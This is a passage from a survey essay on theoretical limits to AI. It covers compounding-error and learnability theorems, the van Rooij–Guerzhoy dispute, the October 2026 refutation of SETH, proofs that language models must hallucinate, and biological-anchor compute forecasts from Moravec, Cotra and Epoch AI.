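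In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles from *The Illusion of Thinking*. Models easily solved River Crossing problems with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible ones. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages, so output limits did not fully explain their failures.

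Elliot Meyerson and colleagues then solved the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, with a small, inexpensive OpenAI model in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Each call to the model saw only the current position and the procedure, and chose one move. Several calls voted on each move, and the system accepted a move once it led the alternatives by a set number of votes. If each vote is wrong 1% of the time and all wrong votes go to the same move, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the chance of accepting the wrong move to about one in a million (1 in 99³).

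Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent. If a model misreads a position the same way every time, the wrong answer wins the vote. The researchers also supplied the procedure and divided the task into single moves, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could plan such a task. But it does answer the compounding-error argument. The theorem in *Faith and Fate* still establishes that a fixed error rate ruins a long enough calculation if nothing corrects the errors. Meyerson and colleagues corrected them at every step, which took several model calls per move on a puzzle that a ten-line program solves in about a second.

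## Arguments that learning itself is intractable

Even if a network can represent the right answer, training still has to find it. Several proofs concern how hard that search is, and people have used them to argue that no feasible amount of data or computation could produce general ability. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that the search can be hard even for a tiny network. They proved that deciding whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can correctly classify a list of examples is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of NP. "Fast" here means polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

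Developers nevertheless train networks with over a trillion parameters. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out, Blum and Rivest's theorem is a worst-case statement. If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, every fast method fails on some lists of examples, but the lists that developers use need not be among those.

The worst case of a problem can be much harder than the typical case. Suppose the task is to find a factor of a 600-digit number. Half of all whole numbers are even, and about 88% have a prime factor below 100, so a program that tries the 25 primes below 100 usually succeeds at once. But nobody has published a practical method for factoring the product of two random 300-digit primes, which is why internet encryption uses such numbers. The difficulty of factoring depends on how the number was chosen, and learning is similarly easier or harder depending on where the data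 comes from.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees sentences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. Every sentence in the language eventually appears, in any order, but the learner never sees a string labeled ungrammatical. The learner succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

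An example with strings of the letter a shows why. Let L₁ contain only "a", let L₂ contain "a" and "aa", and so on, and let L∞ contain every string of a's. A teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses L₁, then adds "aa" and repeats both strings until the learner guesses L₂, and continues in this way. If at some stage the learner never guesses the language being taught, it fails to learn that language. Otherwise, it eventually sees every string in L∞ but keeps changing its guess, so it fails to learn L∞.

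The usual classes of formal grammar include all finite languages, so Gold's theorem applies to them. Some linguists and philosophers used it to argue that children, who are seldom told which sentences are ungrammatical, must be born knowing much of grammar. The same reasoning seemed to rule out learning a language from text alone.

But the proof needs a teacher who chooses the order of examples to mislead the learner. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can identify probabilistic grammars if sentences arrive at random, with the frequencies the grammar gives them. The absence of a sentence is then evidence against grammars that would often produce it. Suppose that in L∞ each extra letter halves a string's probability, so that a quarter of strings have three or more letters. The chance of seeing only "a" and "aa" in 100 examples from L∞ is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so a learner that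 sees this can safely reject L∞.

Gold also required the learner to name the exact grammar, while a language model only has to produce acceptable sentences. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that this is much easier. For any countable list of infinite languages, a method exists that eventually produces only new, valid sentences, even when an adversary chooses the order of the examples, as in Gold's setup. The method may produce only a small part of the language. Real models have done better, and some have learned much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

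### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, published in the 1990s, show that no learning method does better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible rules. Suppose each input is three bits long, so there are eight possible inputs, and an unknown rule labels each one 0 or 1. After a learner has seen the labels of six inputs, four rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules and neither right under the last. On average it gets one out of two, the same as tossing a coin.

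The no-free-lunch theorems, which critics have cited as proof that a general-purpose learner cannot exist, average over all possible rules with equal weight, and almost all of those rules have no pattern. With inputs of 20 bits there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible yes-or-no rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs are shorter than a million bits, so fewer than one rule in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ has a program that short. If real-world rules were drawn evenly from this set, people could not learn anything either. Real data comes from physical processes, grammar and habits, which follow much simpler rules. A learner can beat chance on such data if its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others, suits the data.

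### The 2024 intractability theorem

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claimed to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They were arguing against the idea that machine learning will inevitably produce such systems soon.

They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many perfect examples of human behaviour as needed and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of up to n bits, with a behaviour. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a limit K, that satisfies

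Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program behaves as a person might. The right side is the probability of doing so by chance, plus a margin ε(n), which may be as small as one divided by a fixed power of n. For example, if people might show 10 out of 1,000 behaviours, the probability of matching one by chance is 1%. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs a probability of only 1.0001%. Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too quickly as n grows.

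Van Rooij and colleagues then connected this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver draws examples, each a string of bits labeled 0 or 1, and must work out which of two cases holds, knowing in advance that one of them does. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss.

If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method many times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, the solver would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. A fast method for Ingenia's task would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Shuichi Hirahara had already proved, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), that a problem of this kind is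 NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. So Ingenia's method cannot exist unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that matching people in situations of realistic complexity would take astronomical amounts of time and data. They expected any AI system built in the next few decades to be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. This would be a very strong upper bound on progress, because better chips, more data and new learning methods could not raise it.

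### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) located the mistake in the step that connects the two problems. The solver feeds Ingenia's method examples that have nothing to do with people, so the proof works only if the method can learn from any source of examples that a fast program can generate. Ingenia only needs a method that learns from human behaviour, which is one such source and is highly structured. For instance, human chess moves follow the rules of chess.

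Guerzhoy showed the problem with van Rooij and colleagues' proof by replacing human behaviour with the photographs and labels of ImageNet. The mathematics stays the same, and the conclusion becomes that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, although AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. A worst-case theorem shows that every method fails on some source of data, but van Rooij and colleagues needed to show that human behaviour is such a source.

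"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes its result as a reliable lower bound because its hypothetical engineer, Ingenia, works under easier conditions than real engineers do. Such a bound is valid only if every simplification makes the task easier. Perfect data makes it easier, but replacing human behaviour with arbitrary examples can make it much harder.

Guerzhoy saw serious obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need to define human behaviour mathematically and deal with learning methods whose inductive bias happens to suit that behaviour, as convolutional networks suit natural images. One could instead look for some part of human behaviour that no machine can learn. For example, nobody could predict the messages of a person who encrypts them with a secret random key, but an AI system does not need to predict them. Guerzhoy did not claim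 to have proved that human behaviour is feasible to learn.

Hirahara's hardness result also depends on the length limit K. In the hard cases, a standard technique called Gaussian elimination quickly finds a rule that fits the examples. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also work. A developer who can use the longer program can easily learn from these examples, and AI developers choose the size of their own models. According to Hirahara, as of 2022 nobody had proved that learning is NP-hard when the program may be any practical length, and there were strong obstacles to a proof. Researchers had shown it to be hard under other assumptions, such as those used in cryptography.

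The theorem may well be correct, but the claim about AI depends on the unproved premise that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst possible data, so it is in effect a forecast. The claim is also difficult to test, because van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. And the theorem concerns imitating people, which much of what people want from AI does not require. For example, the systems that proved new theorems in 2026 did not have to behave like mathematicians.

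### Conditional lower bounds and the October 2026 refutation

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), one of the most widely used assumptions behind conditional lower bounds, turned out to be false in October 2026, so many of those bounds lost their support. One of them limited the speed of attention in transformers. The direct method compares every pair of positions in the input, so doubling the input's length quadruples the work. In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles, Pruthuvi Wijewardena and Chinmay Hegde proved that exact attention needs essentially quadratic time if SETH is true.

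The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most k variables. Trying all assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. SETH is the stronger conjecture that, as k grows, no method can do substantially better than trying every assignment.

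The link to attention passes through the orthogonal vectors problem. Given N lists of 0s and 1s, the task is to find two lists that never have a 1 in the same place. To turn k-SAT into this problem, split the variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) possible assignments. For every one of them, write a list with a 1 for each condition that it leaves unmet. Two half-assignments together solve the formula exactly when no condition has a 1 in both lists. If a method could find such a pair in N^(2−ε) steps, k-SAT would take about

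(2^(n/2))^(2−ε) = 2^((1−ε/2)n)

steps, which SETH rules out. Attention also compares every vector with every other, and a fast enough way of computing it would solve orthogonal vectors.

In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm for k-SAT. For any fixed k, its running time is roughly 2 to the power of

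n · log log n / √(log n)

up to a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c. This refutes ETH and therefore SETH, since SETH implies ETH. The fraction shrinks very slowly, though. With natural logarithms and no constant factor, it is still 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰, so the result does little for formulas of practical size. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that its model found a similar algorithm on 16 October while writing 14 million tokens. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month later.

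The theorem about attention is still valid, but its condition is false, so it no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. A fast method for orthogonal vectors would give a faster method for k-SAT, but the reverse does not follow, so the new k-SAT algorithm does not speed up attention. Fortnow makes the same point about everything researchers had derived from ETH and SETH.

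Researchers can still assume directly that orthogonal vectors needs quadratic time, but the evidence is mostly that nobody has found a faster method. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old draft that gives the same reason for believing two similar conjectures, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about shortest paths. ETH had the same kind of support for 27 years. The quadratic bound therefore belongs under "premise withdrawn" as a limit on AI. It never constrained developers much, because they can use approximate attention that skips most pairs.

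The 2024 theorem of van Rooij and colleagues assumes only that some problems in NP have no fast randomised algorithm, which is close to the belief that P and NP differ. It does not depend on ETH or SETH. The new algorithm for k-SAT is still far slower than polynomial time, and Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The October result therefore does not refute the theorem's assumption, and the objections to the theorem are the same as before.

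However, this assumption is weaker than talk of astronomical running times suggests. It rules out polynomial time, but a running time can grow faster than any polynomial and still be manageable. For example, n^(log₂ log₂ n) is not polynomial, but at n = 1,000 it is only about 9 billion steps. Showing that a learning task is out of reach at a particular size requires an estimate of how much computation it needs, which an NP-hardness proof does not give.

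### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

Other theorists accept that models learn a great deal but argue that they will always state some falsehoods. In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published a proof that such errors, known as hallucinations, are inevitable. The proof lists all possible language models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. Because the correct answers are defined to make each model fail, the proof does not show how often a model errs or whether anyone would ask the questions it gets wrong.

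Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a more informative result, which includes an error rate. They considered arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot infer from other facts. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays that are not in its training text. Nothing in that text shows which of these are true, so nearly all of that probability goes to false dates. The bound does not cover facts that appear many times or that follow a rule, such as sums.

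Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to other errors. They proved that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging whether statements are true, apart from some correction terms. They also explained why the errors persist after further training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 10% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.1 points and abstaining has zero, so training for high scores teaches the model to guess.

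A model that abstains does not contradict any of these proofs. Xu and colleagues count every departure from the defined answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", though it is not a false statement. Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to models that reproduce the frequencies of their training text, and a model that has learned to decline questions no longer does that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. The proofs therefore show a trade-off between answering every question and being right, and developers can choose how to balance the two.

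Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks so that wrong answers lose points. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested a different change, a training reward that gave an admission of uncertainty in short factual questions the same credit as a correct answer. After this training, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of general knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. The share of all questions it answered wrongly fell from about three quarters to 27%, while the share it answered correctly fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

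Abstaining works only as far as a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. On *PopQA*, the retrained model still gave wrong answers to most of the questions it chose to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct, and that training on human ratings makes this worse by rewarding confident answers.

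## How much computation human-level AI could need at most

The proofs in the last two sections limit what AI can do, while other arguments limit how late human-level AI could arrive. If some amount of computation is certainly enough for human-level AI, then human-level AI should exist by the time developers can afford that amount. The human brain is the main reason to think such an amount exists, because it is a physical system that does a finite amount of computing. Forecasters have tried to estimate the amount from brains, lifetimes of learning and evolution, and they call these estimates biological anchors.

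### Moravec's brain-sized computers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent thirty years on this calculation. In the early 1970s, AI researchers used computers that did about a million operations per second. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought these were already fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls disagreeing because his computer could not handle even simple stereo vision in real time. He counted switching operations in the brain and arrived at about 10¹² per second, a million times his computer's speed. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he argued that engineers could close the gap in ten years and that machines might match people in the next decade.

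In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec started from the retina because he could compare its work with a computer program's. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10¹³ for the whole brain. A decade later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain are larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*).

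Moravec's hardware forecast did well. Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), recounts that *Mind Children* expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010, along with human-level AI, and says they reached that speed in 2008. By Moravec's own account, several had passed it by 2004, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. A single Nvidia B200 chip now runs at about 45 times his later figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second.

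Human-level AI did not arrive when the hardware did. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1999 Moravec moved his predicted date for human-level AI from 2010 to 2040, while Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 to predict the late 2020s.

Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain* that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. But his brain figure, 10¹⁴ operations per second, covered only the computation needed to run a mind. A learning system must first acquire its abilities, which takes far more computation. Training GPT-3 would have kept a computer of that speed busy for about a century.

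### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, instead estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could pay for it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra was then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Three of her six anchors assume a neural network somewhat larger than a brain. She put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and allowed the network ten times as much. At the usual ratio of computation to parameters, that implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Training then takes

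C = F · H · N

where F is the FLOP needed for each second of experience, N is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters, and H is the effective horizon length, the seconds of experience that make up one example. A model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once. A model that has to learn how to pick up a new profession might need a year of experience for each example.

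Cotra called the horizon length H her biggest source of uncertainty, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and a year. For the long horizon, multiplying 10¹⁶ FLOP per second by 3 × 10⁷ seconds per example and roughly one example per parameter gives 10³⁸ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because existing models needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

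The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, 10²¹ animals alive at any moment, and 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal, about as much as a nematode worm's nervous system performs. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
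| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | Not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime median already includes a correction. Cotra reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would have trained such a system by then, so she ruled out anything lower and gave less probability to values up to 10²⁷.

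### How the limit became a median

Only the evolution anchor works as a limit. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so a computation that repeated the process should be enough. Cotra thought engineers could succeed with less computation, because animal populations were larger than the search required and survival is a noisy measure of intelligence. Even so, she gave only a 90% probability that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough. She considered 75% defensible too, but saw no good case for 50% or less.

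Cotra's headline date came from the middle of the table. The three anchors with the lowest estimates carry 35% of the weight and the medium-horizon network brings the total to 65%, so the median falls within the medium-horizon estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the median as 10³⁵ FLOP, a million times less than the evolution anchor. Cotra combined this distribution with projections of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

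The year 2052 is therefore a point forecast and could be wrong in either direction. Cotra wrote that the weights depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. Scott Alexander later noted in Astral Codex Ten that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's dates, so the evolution anchor had almost no effect on the median.

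### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky's critique, written as a dialogue, begins with Moravec. He argued that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from graphs, but they know little about the second and almost nothing about the third, and not knowing any one of them is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

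He was also confident that a human-level mind could run on less computation than the brain uses. Chips can perform billions of steps in sequence, while a brain gets through about 100 in the time it takes to recognise something. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. He added that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for computing than thermodynamics requires. So the amount of computation the brain uses is not a minimum. Whether it is a maximum depends on what builders know, because someone who does not know how to build a mind can waste any amount of computation.

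One defence in Yudkowsky's dialogue is that Cotra's estimate is at least a soft upper bound, since any new discovery would only bring AI sooner. He replied that ignorance can also increase the computation needed. Cotra's proposal already used about ten trillion times the computation that earlier forecasters had estimated from a single brain.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how people will build transformative AI and how closely its date should follow the compute estimates. In his earlier article on bounding, he had agreed that nobody was likely to build it in one giant run of trial and error, but he still thought the anchors limited which probabilities a reasonable person could hold. He put the chance of transformative AI by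 2100 at two in three and could not see a good case for less than one in three. He put the chance by 2036 at no less than 10% and could not see a good case for more than 50%.

The later of these dates can't be tested yet, and fast progress doesn't contradict them. The cap on 2036 has held up less well. Alexander writes that current opinion mostly ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. An argument that some amount of computation is enough can support a latest date, but it doesn't count against an earlier one. To argue against earlier dates, Karnofsky had to rely on the claim that human-level AI would probably need something close to the amounts in the table.

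### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a version of the argument in 2021 that depends much less on biology. He asked what researchers could build in a few years if computers in 2020 had become a trillion times, or twelve orders of magnitude, more powerful. His suggestions included a brain-sized game-playing agent trained on an enormous range of games, a language model far larger than GPT-3 with many copies working together, simulated evolution, and a scanned brain running on a computer. If one of these would very probably work, the computation needed lies within those twelve orders of magnitude. Forecasters should then spread their probability across all twelve, with a fair share on the first few, which developers were going to reach soon.

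GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra's median estimate of the computation needed was about 10³⁵, so her weights gave only about even odds that twelve more orders of magnitude would be enough. Kokotajlo thought the odds were much better. He based this on a list of imagined projects, so his argument, like Cotra's weights, is not a proof. Its advantage is that it describes specific systems that engineers can judge. The step from "very probably enough" to "possibly soon" also does not depend on the list being right in detail.

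### The cost of evolution's environment

The evolution anchor counts the computation done by nervous systems, but rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the environment in which animals evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected this and other objections in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Jennifer Lin, one of the critics, listed three missing parts: a complex environment, the range of body and brain designs that evolution could explore, and a way for the simulated animals to sense the environment and act in it. Lin did not think the technology for this would cause delays, but expected the simulation to take a significant share of the total compute.

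Estimates of the missing cost differ enormously:

| Proposed change | Evolution anchor after the change (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Add a simulated environment (Nuño Sempere) | 10⁴¹, since the addition is negligible |
| Count everything the Sun's energy could have computed on Earth (Ege Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| Allow for the chance that evolution on Earth was lucky (Ege Erdil) | Up to 10⁴⁷ |
| Simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule (a blogger called meanderingmoose) | 10⁶⁰ |

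Erdil's 10⁴⁵ is the most defensible upper bound on the computation evolution performed. He divided the energy Earth received from the Sun by the Landauer limit on the energy of computation, so he didn't have to guess which processes mattered. Ahuja and Schmidt considered that too generous because nothing on Earth computes so efficiently. They used the energy efficiency of the human body or brain instead and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure. Their lower estimates rely on the assumption that the average living thing processes information no more efficiently than a person does.

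The allowance for luck is harder to dismiss. Intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, no matter how many other planets it failed to evolve on, so its evolution on Earth does not show that rerunning evolution once would produce it again. The evolution anchor is therefore not a strict upper bound, and Cotra had reason to put a 10% probability on needing more computation than any anchor implies.

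Whichever figure is right, buying more hardware would not provide enough computation. Estimates of power and chip efficiency for 2030 and after imply runs of around 10³¹ FLOP on 6 GW, ten orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Cotra's date for affording 10⁴¹ FLOP therefore depended heavily on better algorithms reducing the requirement.

### Scoring the inputs

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model by letting AI speed up AI research, which moved the median date from the 2050s to the early 2040s. Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra. Cotra and Davidson were both close on how fast spending would grow and how fast chips would get cheaper. Spending has kept up since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and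 threefold at OpenAI. Neither forecaster allowed for longer training runs, but that was a smaller omission.

The forecasters' large error was in algorithmic progress. They expected about 30% a year, but Epoch AI measured about 200%, a threefold gain. In Alexander's comparison, training compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved 3.0-fold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold (the figures are rounded). He puts the forecasters' expectation for the two combined at 3.6-fold, coincidentally the same as the measured growth in compute alone.

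The number of years needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The two middle rows of the table correct one input at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs as expected | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Measured compute growth, expected algorithmic progress | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
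| Expected compute growth, measured algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Both as measured | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error, and correcting that part alone would have cut the wait by eight and a half years. Epoch AI currently estimates that compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, which would shorten the wait in the last row to about ten years.

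With steady 3.6-fold growth a year from 2020, the crossing in the first row ends in 2042. Cotra's date is 2052, so growth in her forecast cannot stay at that rate throughout. Crox estimated slower growth in Davidson's original model, about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the crossing takes 30 years and ends in 2050.

Alexander reports that Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 instead of about 2040. Faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Unlike the growth rates, which were measured, the 2.5% is a rough guess, so the agreement between 2030 and current expectations supports the model less than it seems to.

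### Why the algorithmic estimate was so low

Cotra relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured how much compute six image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's score. The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, a figure also used in the limit on run length. This is about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, about 1.3-fold a year, because researchers could aim directly at a benchmark such as ImageNet, while nobody could yet aim at a transformative system, and because such a system might need progress on several separate problems at once.

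Both steps made the estimate too low, and most of the error came from the study. Matching AlexNet is an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the improvements for it. Alexander reports later research showing that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and leading AI systems work on the hard ones. Small experiments can also miss gains that appear only in large runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some improvements to language models helped at a small scale, while others began to help only as compute increased.

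Cotra warned that many readers would want to change this number, and two critics questioned it. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave the algorithmic forecast as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed in 2022 that progress would be faster. He also objected that Cotra had entered algorithmic progress and chip prices as fixed values. Using ranges instead would have shown much more uncertainty about early dates.

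Newer estimates are higher, but they disagree. A 2024 estimate for language models found a halving time of eight months, which is about the same as the threefold yearly gain that Crox and Alexander use. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain between 2023 and 2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, measured by how much less compute later models needed to match an earlier one. A commenter on the forum version objected that the result depends largely on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. Catching up with an inefficient model is easier than improving on the best methods, so the higher figures probably overstate progress at the frontier.

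### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI derived an upper limit from scaling laws instead of biology. Suppose a model writes scientific papers and an expert tries to tell them from papers by people. If the expert cannot do so within the length of a paper, the model can do that part of a scientist's job. A scaling law predicts how soon the expert would notice. The removable part of the model's error, L − L∞, is also the average evidence that each token gives a perfect judge. If the judge stops at odds of nine to one, the number of tokens needed is about

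k = s · ln(9) / (L − L∞)

where s is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses 53 for s and a range for k with a midpoint of about 21,000 tokens. With these values, the removable error must fall to about 0.0055. By the scaling law DeepMind fitted for its Chinchilla model, the least computation that achieves this is about 10³⁴ FLOP, used to train a network of about 10¹⁵ parameters on 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens. That many tokens is roughly 7,000 times the estimated stock of public human text.

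The estimate is extremely sensitive to k and s. In the fitted law, compute rises with about the 6.5th power of k, so a text ten times as long needs about three million times more compute. Epoch AI's 80% range for k, from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, alone changes the compute estimate by 13 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimated both k and s by polling its own staff. The mathematics of the limit is sound if the scaling law holds that far out, but the limit's value is a best guess.

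Epoch AI then used this limit to make a forecast. It called the limit a soft upper bound because developers might find a method that needs less computation than training a model to imitate human reasoning. To get a central estimate, it multiplied the number of orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP became about 3 × 10³¹. Combined with trends in spending, chips and algorithms, this gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2025 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2084. Epoch AI described these dates as an extrapolation, not its considered view.

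Transformative AI did not arrive by the early end of that range, which is unsurprising because the forecast gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by then. The median is still three years away. Epoch AI switched off the interactive version in March 2024 but left the code available. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Epoch's later model, GATE, estimates the compute requirement as Cotra did and adds the effect of AI on AI research.

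### What nobody can test yet

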